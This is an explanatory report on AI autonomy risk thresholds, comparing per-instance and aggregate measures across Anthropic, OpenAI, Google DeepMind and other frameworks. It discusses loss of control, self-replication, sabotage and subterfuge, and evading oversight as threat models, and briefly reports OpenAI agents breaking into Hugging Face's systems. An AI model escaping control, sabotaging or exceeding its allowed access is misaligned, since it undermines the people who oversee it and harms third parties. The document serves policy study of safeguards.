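# Autonomy risk thresholds for AI: counting what one instance can do or what all instances do together

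## What does an autonomy risk threshold measure?

An autonomy risk threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a developer or government treats an AI system's ability to act without human direction as dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers state which capabilities or uses call for which precautions. Some laws contain related thresholds. If a measured quantity passes the set level, the framework or law requires specific steps, such as testing the model further, delaying its release, or guarding its weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model) against theft.

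*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates a threshold's metric, which is what is measured, from its function, which is what a high reading leads to. The EU AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and puts stricter duties on the provider. The number of operations is a trigger, meaning a quantity that starts a duty. A trigger may be only a proxy for the risk, as it is here, since the operations do no harm in themselves.

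Company frameworks tend to work in two steps, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if it were released without extra safeguards. If so, the developer asks whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to go ahead. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds.

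The autonomy risks in these documents are mainly automated AI research, self-replication and loss of control. In automated AI research, models do the work of expert researchers, which speeds up AI development, perhaps past the point where people can oversee it. In self-replication, a model copies itself across servers, manages its own deployment and earns the money to keep running. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as "one or more" general-purpose systems escaping anyone's control with no clear way of getting it back, so the definition covers both a single system and several.

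Evidence about these risks is thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. They called autonomous replication "speculative" because they had only two studies of it, with conflicting results. Their review covers only systems available by mid-2025. Still, people setting autonomy thresholds have no long record of accidents to calibrate them on, so they have to choose what to count more by argument than from data.

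### Four kinds of threshold

Thresholds are usually classified by what they measure. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four kinds.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computing used to train a model. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, since a small model may have a harmful ability and a large one may have none. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues therefore want it used only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds the relevant objection that training compute leaves out how widely people distribute and adopt a model.

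Risk thresholds directly limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use them. US aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failure modes needed for such a figure, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

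The aviation figure is a rate per flight-hour. If airlines double their flying, the expected number of failures doubles, even though every aircraft still complies. A limit per unit therefore limits the total only if something else limits the number of units.

Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. They are the most common kind in company frameworks because abilities are more closely tied to harm than training compute is, and easier to measure than risk. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after its release.

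An outcome-based threshold, as the Forum defines it, starts with an intolerable outcome and a set of scenarios that lead to it. The assessor then tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta's framework used this approach. The test is a forecast of what the model could bring about.

This classification does not settle whether a threshold applies to one instance or to all instances together. For example, the capability threshold "the model can automate AI research" could mean that one running copy can do a researcher's job from start to finish, or that all the developer's copies, working at once, get through as much research as the human staff did. The two claims need different tests.

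### One instance or all of them

An instance, or copy, of a model is one running process with its own task and its own context (the text and data it is working from). Many instances can run from the same weights. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a context window and an initial user, which is roughly one chat session. It treats instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as a bank account.

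It is not always clear what counts as one instance. Under Chan and colleagues' rule, regenerating a reply in a chat creates a new instance, so a program that drafts a hundred answers and keeps the best would count as a hundred instances, although its user sees one assistant. An instance can also start other instances and give each one part of the job. Below, a helper with its own context and task counts as a separate instance. Anyone writing a rule that limits the number of instances has to decide first how to count such cases.

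Several other quantities need names:

- A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or a piece of one. Providers usually meter use in tokens.
- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that went into producing a model.
- Inference compute is the number of operations that go into running it, whether for one task or in total.
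- Throughput is the amount of useful work that all instances together complete per unit of time.

A developer uses most of a model's training compute before release, but inference compute adds up for as long as anyone uses the model. Each can also partly replace the other. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, gives the hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can sample many answers or reason at length. The example shows why "what one instance can do" is incomplete unless it specifies how much compute that instance may use.

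A model crosses a per-instance threshold when a single instance can do a specified thing, such as completing a week of a skilled engineer's work without help. The result depends on the model's weights and on the tools and computing budget the tester allowed, but not on how many instances the developer runs.

An aggregate threshold is crossed when a total over all instances reaches a specified level. The total can measure either inputs or outcomes. Input thresholds count copies, tokens, hours of agent activity or inference compute. An example would be a rule that imposed extra duties on anyone running more than 100,000 instances at once. An input total depends on how the model is deployed, so it can change within an hour without a new model or further training.

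The outcome form measures what the instances achieve together, such as how many staff they replace or how much faster AI research goes. Unlike the Forum's outcome-based threshold, it concerns a combined result, usually one that has already begun to show. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose one such threshold for automated AI research. A model meets it by causing AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They tested this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. On a composite index of benchmark scores, it scored 16 points higher than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline trend of about 16, which is below the threshold.

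That calculation does not require counting instances. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separate progress caused by AI from progress caused by a bigger hardware budget. Inputs are also an imperfect guide to outcomes, because doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress, according to Anthropic's policy, which they quote. A developer could run twice as many research agents and get far less than twice the result, so measuring inputs and measuring outcomes can lead to different conclusions about the same fleet.

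The AI industry already worries about a version of this counting problem, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep." Several models each add a small amount of risk, and the total grows even though no model crosses its own threshold. Risk creep involves models from different developers rather than copies of one model, but the risks add up in the same way.

### The factors of throughput

Throughput is the product of four factors:

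**throughput = number of instances × tasks attempted per instance per hour × success rate × value per task**

Value here means the average value of a successful task, in any suitable unit, such as dollars or the hours a skilled person would have needed. The equation is then true by definition. But it can be wrong to assume that the values of individual tasks add up. If a thousand instances all find the same software bug, they have found only one bug, so the average value per successful task must be lowered accordingly.

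Anterola and colleagues use an equation of the same form for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The number of attempts takes the place of the first two factors above, so AI can raise expected harm by increasing attempts even if the success rate stays the same. They multiply the result by a further factor for the conditions of release, so the same model can have a higher expected harm with open weights than behind a restricted interface. They do not extend the harm equation to automated AI research, because they see no feasible way yet to model the pathways to harm. For autonomy risks, then, the throughput equation measures how much work is done, but not how much danger comes with a given amount of work.

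A per-instance test measures only one of the equation's four factors, the success rate, at a chosen difficulty. An evaluator picks a set of tasks, gives one instance a budget of time and tokens, and records how often it succeeds. The choice of tasks fixes the value per task. The budget fixes how many tasks an instance could get through in an hour, or the test leaves this out. The number of instances stays at one even with ten repeat runs, because the evaluator uses them to estimate a success rate and does not add their output together. Results are commonly reported as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

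An input-based aggregate threshold limits the number of instances, or a related quantity such as total tokens, regardless of whether the work succeeds. An outcome-based threshold limits what all the instances accomplish together, or some effect of that work.

Whoever deploys a model usually decides how many instances to run, within the limits of the hardware they can get. But a model that can copy itself and pay for its own servers has some control over that number too, so testing a single instance for self-replication is also relevant to what all instances could do together.

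### Two deployments

Two hypothetical deployments show how much the formulations can differ. Deployment A has 100 instances of a model that can finish tasks of up to a week alone, while Deployment B has one million instances of a model that can finish only tasks of up to an hour. Suppose, for simplicity, that a week means 40 working hours, both models work at the pace of a skilled person, each succeeds half the time at its longest tasks, and a finished task is worth the hours it would have taken that person.

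| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Tasks attempted per instance per hour | 1/40 | 1 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Value per finished task, in skilled-human hours | 40 | 1 |
| Throughput, in skilled-human hours per hour | 50 | 500,000 |

A does the work of 50 people, and B does the work of half a million. Only A meets a per-instance threshold of one week of unaided work, while only B meets an input threshold of 100,000 instances or an outcome threshold of, say, 10,000 skilled-human hours of work per hour.

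The factor of 10,000 between them depends heavily on the last of those assumptions. If value is measured in hours, task length cancels out (a week-long task is worth 40 times as much and takes 40 times as long), so only the number of instances matters. If hours are the wrong unit, a week-long task would have to be worth 400,000 times as much as a one-hour task for A to match B. That looks absurd for routine programming, but less absurd for work that cannot be divided into hours at all, because a million instances of B's model would not produce it. A's model could presumably also do B's one-hour tasks, and with more hardware its owner could run a million copies of it.

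Whether A, B, both or neither should trigger the stronger safeguards depends on how much of the dangerous work can be split into short pieces, and on whether anyone can measure either deployment well enough to apply the rule.

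## What do AI companies' current thresholds count?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define most of their autonomy thresholds by outcomes, such as how much of the company's own research AI could take over or how much faster AI progress has become. A few clauses depend on what one instance can do. None of the three sets a numerical limit on copies, tokens or inference compute, so the million instances in Deployment B would not cross any threshold because of their number alone.

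Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, with a changelog that explains many of the revisions. Over those versions, its thresholds moved from counting what a single instance can do towards counting the combined effect of all instances.

### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for self-replication (which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation"). A model that reached it needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which requires more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically raise the safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, did not require the next level of safeguards.

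Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) sets the checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. This is a per-instance threshold. Deployment A's model can finish week-long tasks, so it would probably reach the threshold. Deployment B's model would not, however many copies its owner ran, because it can only finish tasks of up to an hour.

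Anthropic had also added a threshold for automated AI research and development (AI R&D) in 2024, and in March 2025 it split this in two. A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This is close to a per-instance threshold because the unit is one job, but Anthropic did not specify that a single instance must do the whole job. A series of instances that pass notes to each other for months might qualify. The definition also has no cost limit, so a system that cost fifty times an employee's salary would seem to qualify.

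AI R&D-5, the higher level, is an aggregate threshold defined by an outcome. It requires a dramatic acceleration in "effective" training compute, a measure that accounts for improvements in algorithms as well as the raw number of operations. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of 3, which together give growth of about 35-fold a year. The threshold is roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year, observed or projected by Anthropic, which is about what two years at the earlier rate would produce (35²).

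The last factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true figure were 2, the yearly baseline would be about 24 and the threshold about 550. Growth is measured for the world's most capable model, whoever builds it, and includes growth in hardware. A boom in chip production could in principle cause 1,000-fold growth in a year without help from AI researchers, although Anthropic's definition begins with a model's ability to cause the acceleration.

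Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model was below the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint to rule out both R&D levels. That is reasonable for AI R&D-4, because a system that cannot do an afternoon's work is unlikely to be able to do a researcher's job. But AI R&D-5 is an aggregate threshold, so ruling it out with this per-instance test also requires assuming that no number of instances limited to shorter tasks could double the pace of AI progress.

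### Replacing the research staff

In February 2026, Anthropic reported on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it wanted.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no entry-level threshold. Its R&D threshold applies to AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. The bar for research automation therefore rose from the work of one junior employee to that of a whole team. As a working test, Anthropic would ask whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

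The rewrite also changed what Anthropic commits to do when a model crosses the threshold. In version 2.1, AI R&D-5 required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model's weights. In version 3.0, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap once a model reaches the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic calls the Roadmap's contents public goals, not hard commitments. It still recommends the stronger protections for the industry, but does not promise to adopt them if its competitors do not.

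Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, sets an R&D threshold that can be met in either of two ways. The substitution clause is met if Anthropic's models can replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of 5. The acceleration clause is met if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. The substitution clause is in one respect easier to meet than version 3.0's single working test, because it applies even if progress has not accelerated.

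The substitution clause is an aggregate threshold stated as an outcome, since it covers the work of the whole staff and doesn't specify how many instances do it. It is also hypothetical, because the models only have to be able to replace the researchers. Anthropic could meet the condition while still employing all of them.

Its cost limit indirectly limits the number of instances. If a company may spend up to a given multiple of its research payroll, the largest fleet that counts is:

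**maximum instances = cost multiple × yearly staff cost ÷ (hourly cost per instance × 8,760 hours)**

Suppose 1,000 researchers cost $1 million each per year, and an instance costs $10 an hour to run. A budget of five times the researchers' cost would pay for about 57,000 instances working around the clock, and a budget equal to their cost would pay for about 11,400. If the hourly cost fell to $1, the larger budget would pay for about 570,000. A model that was too expensive to cross the threshold can therefore cross it later, with the same weights, because hardware has become cheaper.

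This cost limit excludes cases where a company could replace its staff only by spending absurd amounts. Setting it at five times the cost of people, rather than equal to it, means the threshold is reached sooner, which is sensible if running costs are falling quickly. Anthropic does not specify how to price computing that it could otherwise sell, or whether the threshold applies when the cost is within the limit but the company cannot get enough hardware, and either choice could change whether the threshold is met.

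### Doubling the pace of progress

The acceleration clause is also defined by an outcome. For it to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

A footnote defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate means a gain of about 81-fold. Doubling the yearly gain itself would give only an 18-fold gain.

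In this example, research would have to go three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress on its own, which is harder than the word "double" suggests. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

In version 3.0, "doubling" could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it meant the rate of progress. This threshold is normally harder to reach, because researchers who get twice as much done still have to wait for hardware and experiments.

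Version 3.4 raised it again. The clause in version 3.2, which Anterola and colleagues quote in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used one baseline. The July version uses two, and progress has to be twice as fast as both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations. If *e* is the expected rate, *h* the fastest historical rate and *r* the actual rate, the condition is:

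**r ≥ 2 × the larger of e and h**

Suppose the fastest past rate of progress was 10 units a year, and that without AI's help it would now have slowed to 4 because good ideas are harder to find. AI does enough research to keep the rate at 10. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than its past peak, so the clause does not apply. Anthropic says it made the revision because of cases like this. It argues that the trend could well stay steady instead of accelerating if other factors keep slowing progress while AI keeps speeding it up.

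A second edit also makes the threshold harder to meet. Version 3.2 required only that a continuation of the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, which is hard to rule out for almost any speed-up. Version 3.4 requires that it "seems likely to lead" to such acceleration.

They suit Anthropic's stated aim of detecting the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, but they are less suited to a concern with human oversight. In the example above, AI accounts for more than half of all progress, and people may understand little of what it does, yet the acceleration clause does not apply. The substitution clause applies only if the models could replace everyone. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting either condition.

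The words "observe or expect" make the clause easier to meet because they let Anthropic act on a forecast, as it did in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

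However, some of the policy's consequences depend on individual models. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the automated R&D threshold, and a heavily redacted risk report on such a model must go to an outside reviewer. If the threshold is judged for the company as a whole, it is unclear which model, if any, should carry the label. Unlike a per-instance threshold, an aggregate threshold therefore needs a rule for assigning the label to models.

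It is also uncertain when a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the early-warning threshold had already been crossed by then. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always recognised faster progress straight away. Anthropic was also considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

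### A threshold that depends on use

The first column of Anthropic's table is titled "Capability or usage threshold". Usage matters most in the row called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 and "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in version 3.4. This row covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It applies only if these conditions together make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

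This threshold combines autonomy and subterfuge, which evaluators can test on a single instance, with reliance and access, which depend on how a company uses the model and can grow after testing ends. A model that summarises meetings in January may be writing most of the training code by June. If its autonomy and subterfuge were already moderate, it could cross the threshold during those months with no change to its weights.

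This clause comes closest of any in the three companies' policies to an input-based aggregate threshold, but Anthropic does not define how many tasks, tokens or decisions make a system highly relied on. A count alone would also be a poor measure of reliance, because a few instances with authority over training could matter more than a million that answer customer questions.

A second usage rule in version 3.4 requires Anthropic's regular risk reports to cover any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". As with the first rule, the requirement depends on the scale of use, and Anthropic decides what counts as large.

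### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A model reaches High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This is an aggregate threshold based on outcomes, because it measures impact across the research staff, although it describes that impact as one assistant per researcher. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, the model would have to add as much as 1,000 such engineers would, whether each researcher used one instance or fifty.

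The per-researcher wording also makes the total assistance required depend on the size of the research staff. If OpenAI doubled that staff, the same instances would provide only half an assistant per researcher. An evaluation of one instance can show that the model would make a good assistant, but it cannot by itself show that the model has changed how the company works, because that also depends on whether people use it.

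Either of two conditions meets OpenAI's Critical threshold. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and this is a per-instance threshold. The second, which it calls a lagging indicator, is an outcome in which a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). That pace has to hold for several months.

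The lagging indicator is a much higher bar than Anthropic's acceleration clause. If the baseline for both is the 9-fold yearly gain in Anthropic's footnote, three months of progress bring a gain of about 1.7-fold at the normal rate, 3-fold at double that rate, and about 16-fold at five times that rate. This comparison is approximate because the two companies use different baselines and measures of progress, but the gap is too large to be explained by those differences.

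A lagging indicator also delays confirmation. If each generation takes four weeks and the pace must last three months, the developer will have built about three generations of models before it can tell that it has crossed the line. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but only if people agree on what it means. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defined how a superhuman research scientist differs from existing systems that are superhuman at narrow tasks. It adds that, in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. That leaves OpenAI to interpret the vague condition itself.

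This framework sets no threshold for self-replication. OpenAI made it a research category instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes such categories as covering risks that are poorly understood or that nobody can yet evaluate well. Anthropic had moved replication from a trigger to a checkpoint six months earlier. Both companies therefore gave less weight to the autonomy risk that most clearly depends on what one instance can do, while giving more to automated research.

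These definitions may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and an upcoming model, Astra, approached a Critical level for cyberattacks. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing Critical threshold to classify the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's containment, monitoring and misuse protections at each stage of a model's life.

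### Google DeepMind and other developers

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has separate levels for automating AI research and for accelerating it. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at approximately comparable all-inclusive cost. This is an outcome threshold with a stricter cost limit than Anthropic's. A system that did the work for three times the cost of the staff would be within Anthropic's factor of 5, but its cost would be hard to call comparable.

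The amount of work required is less clear. "Any team" could mean every such team, which would be close to Anthropic's entire research staff, or just one. A model that could replace a group of six people who tune training software, but not the group that invents new architectures, would meet the threshold only under the second reading.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level only after someone has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates as a result. Google DeepMind gives no multiple. A model that could double the pace of research does not meet this condition while it is unused, whereas Anthropic could act on an expected speedup. Google DeepMind's framework also has instrumental reasoning levels, which concern whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Evaluators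 can look for these abilities in a single instance.

Amazon's 2025 framework has a threshold for AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. It sets no cost limit. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, said in its 2024 policy that it would run a full programme of dangerous-capability tests if a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This is the simplest kind of per-instance trigger, and it is easy to check but only loosely related to autonomy.

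xAI, in its 2025 framework, addressed loss of control partly through honesty. It aimed to keep a model's rate of lying below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. Like the aviation limit on failures per flight-hour, this is a rate per unit, so it does not limit the total number of lies.

### The clauses side by side

| Developer and clause | What meets it | Form | Number or cost limit |
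|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, checkpoint | Wide range of software tasks done autonomously | Per-instance | 2–8 expert hours per task |
| Anthropic 2.1, AI R&D-4 | Automating an entry-level researcher's job | Close to per-instance | None |
| Anthropic 2.1, AI R&D-5 | Two years of progress in one | Outcome | About 1,000-fold in a year |
| Anthropic 3.4, substitution | Ability to replace the entire research staff | Outcome | Cost within a factor of 5 |
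| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration | Faster AI progress, plausibly due to automation | Outcome | Double both baselines |
| Anthropic 3.4, high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance and access, with moderate autonomy and subterfuge | Per-instance abilities combined with total use | None |
| OpenAI 2, High | Impact of an assistant for every researcher | Outcome, per researcher | One mid-career engineer each |
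| OpenAI 2, Critical (leading) | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Per-instance | None |
| OpenAI 2, Critical (lagging) | Much faster generational improvement | Outcome | One-fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, automation | Automating any AI research team | Outcome | Approximately comparable cost |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, acceleration | AI progress already substantially faster | Outcome | None |
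| Google DeepMind 3.0, instrumental reasoning | Ability to undermine human control | Per-instance | None |
| Amazon, automated AI R&D | Replacing human researchers | Outcome | None |
| Magic, benchmark trigger | High score on programming problems | Per-instance | Above 50% |
| xAI, honesty | Too many lies under pressure | Per-instance rate | One in two |

Assessors don't have to count instances to apply the outcome thresholds, but two assessors could still disagree about Deployment B. Under the substitution clause, B meets the threshold if its instances could together, at an acceptable cost, do everything that a research staff does. That depends on how far research can be split into one-hour pieces, which the wording doesn't settle.

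## When can many instances do what one instance cannot?

Many instances can do what one cannot if the work splits into pieces that one instance can manage and someone can tell good results from bad ones. They can also succeed at a task that a single instance nearly always fails. Adding more instances does little if one instance has no chance of succeeding or nobody can recognise a correct answer.

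Many instances can make up for the limited ability of one by attempting a task repeatedly, splitting it into checked steps, or working in parallel. Each method has a simple formula that assumes ideal conditions, and real systems mostly do worse.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and *k* attempts are independent of each other. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

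**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. If p is one in a million, that is three million attempts, which Deployment B could make in three hours if each attempt took an hour.

Evaluators can easily miss abilities this unreliable. If the success rate is 1%, an evaluator who runs ten trials will see ten failures about 90% of the time.

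*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts helped the models of that time. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests that check a proposed fix. The model solved 15.9% of the problems when given one attempt at each, and at least one of its 250 attempts succeeded on 56% of them. The best single-attempt system used stronger models and solved 43%.

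That is a large gain, but far less than the formula gives if p is the average success rate. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts would have solved about 99% of them. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000, while the formula gives 86% using the average rate. The formula applies to each problem separately, and a model may solve some problems often and others almost never. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

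Copies of one model also share its gaps and misconceptions, so their errors are correlated. If one copy fails because it lacks the necessary knowledge, a thousand more will probably fail for the same reason.

When one of many attempts produces a correct answer, someone still has to identify it. Brown and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when they chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

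A slightly unreliable checker can cause the same problem. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and that p is again 1%. In a hundred attempts, it will accept on average one correct answer and about one wrong one. In 10,000 attempts, it will accept about a hundred of each, so about half of the accepted answers will still be wrong.

### Splitting a task into checked steps

A long task usually fails if any of its steps fails. If a task has 20 steps and an instance gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Now suppose each of the *n* steps gets up to *k* independent attempts, and a reliable checker recognises a success:

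**P(whole task succeeds) = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ**

With three attempts, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole task succeeds 98% of the time.

Checking after every step matters more than the extra attempts, because it catches a mistake before later steps build on it. Three attempts at the entire 20-step task, with a check only at the end, would succeed 32% of the time.

The extra attempts also add little work. If work on each step stops at the first success, the whole task takes about 22 step attempts on average instead of 20. One instance could make them all in sequence, given a good checker and enough time. Using several instances saves time, and a second instance can review the work without having seen the reasoning that led to a mistake.

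The 98% success rate depends heavily on the checker. If the checker misses half of all mistakes, and any missed mistake ruins the result, the rate falls to 34%. Some work has no useful intermediate checks. A research team, for example, may not know for months whether it chose the right direction.

Someone also has to divide the task. A model that can only do one-hour tasks may be unable to plan a month-long project, in which case its instances need a plan from a person or a stronger model.

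### Parallel work

Many instances can also finish a job sooner than one. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the gain. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and *N* instances divide the rest evenly, then:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ [s + (1 − s) ÷ N]**

| Share done in sequence | 10 instances | 100 instances | 1,000,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |
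| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |

If a fraction s of a job must be done sequentially, the speed-up from adding instances can never exceed 1/s. When 10% of a job is sequential, a million instances finish it barely faster than a few hundred do. This limit applies only within a single job. Deployment B can work through a million unrelated jobs at full speed because none of them has to wait for another.

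Amdahl's law doesn't account for the work of coordination, which grows with team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use by teams of agents that built web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose, while total use per team kept growing. This finding is about expense, which an owner with a large budget may accept.

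### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Comparisons between teams and single agents are often unfair because the team uses more tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave both the same total reasoning budget, tools and prompts. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations.

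Two of the team designs show how much organisation matters. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. The team columns below show the change relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
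|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | About 0 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis splits well because one agent can read a company's filings while another looks at news, and a lead agent can combine what they find. In a game that requires players to make objects from materials in a fixed order, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three actions. Centralised teams gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, and so spent much of their budget on messages about the task.

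Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The largest gains therefore came where a per-instance test would give a low score, but a low score does not guarantee a gain, as the command-line results show.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, while single agents failed 53%.

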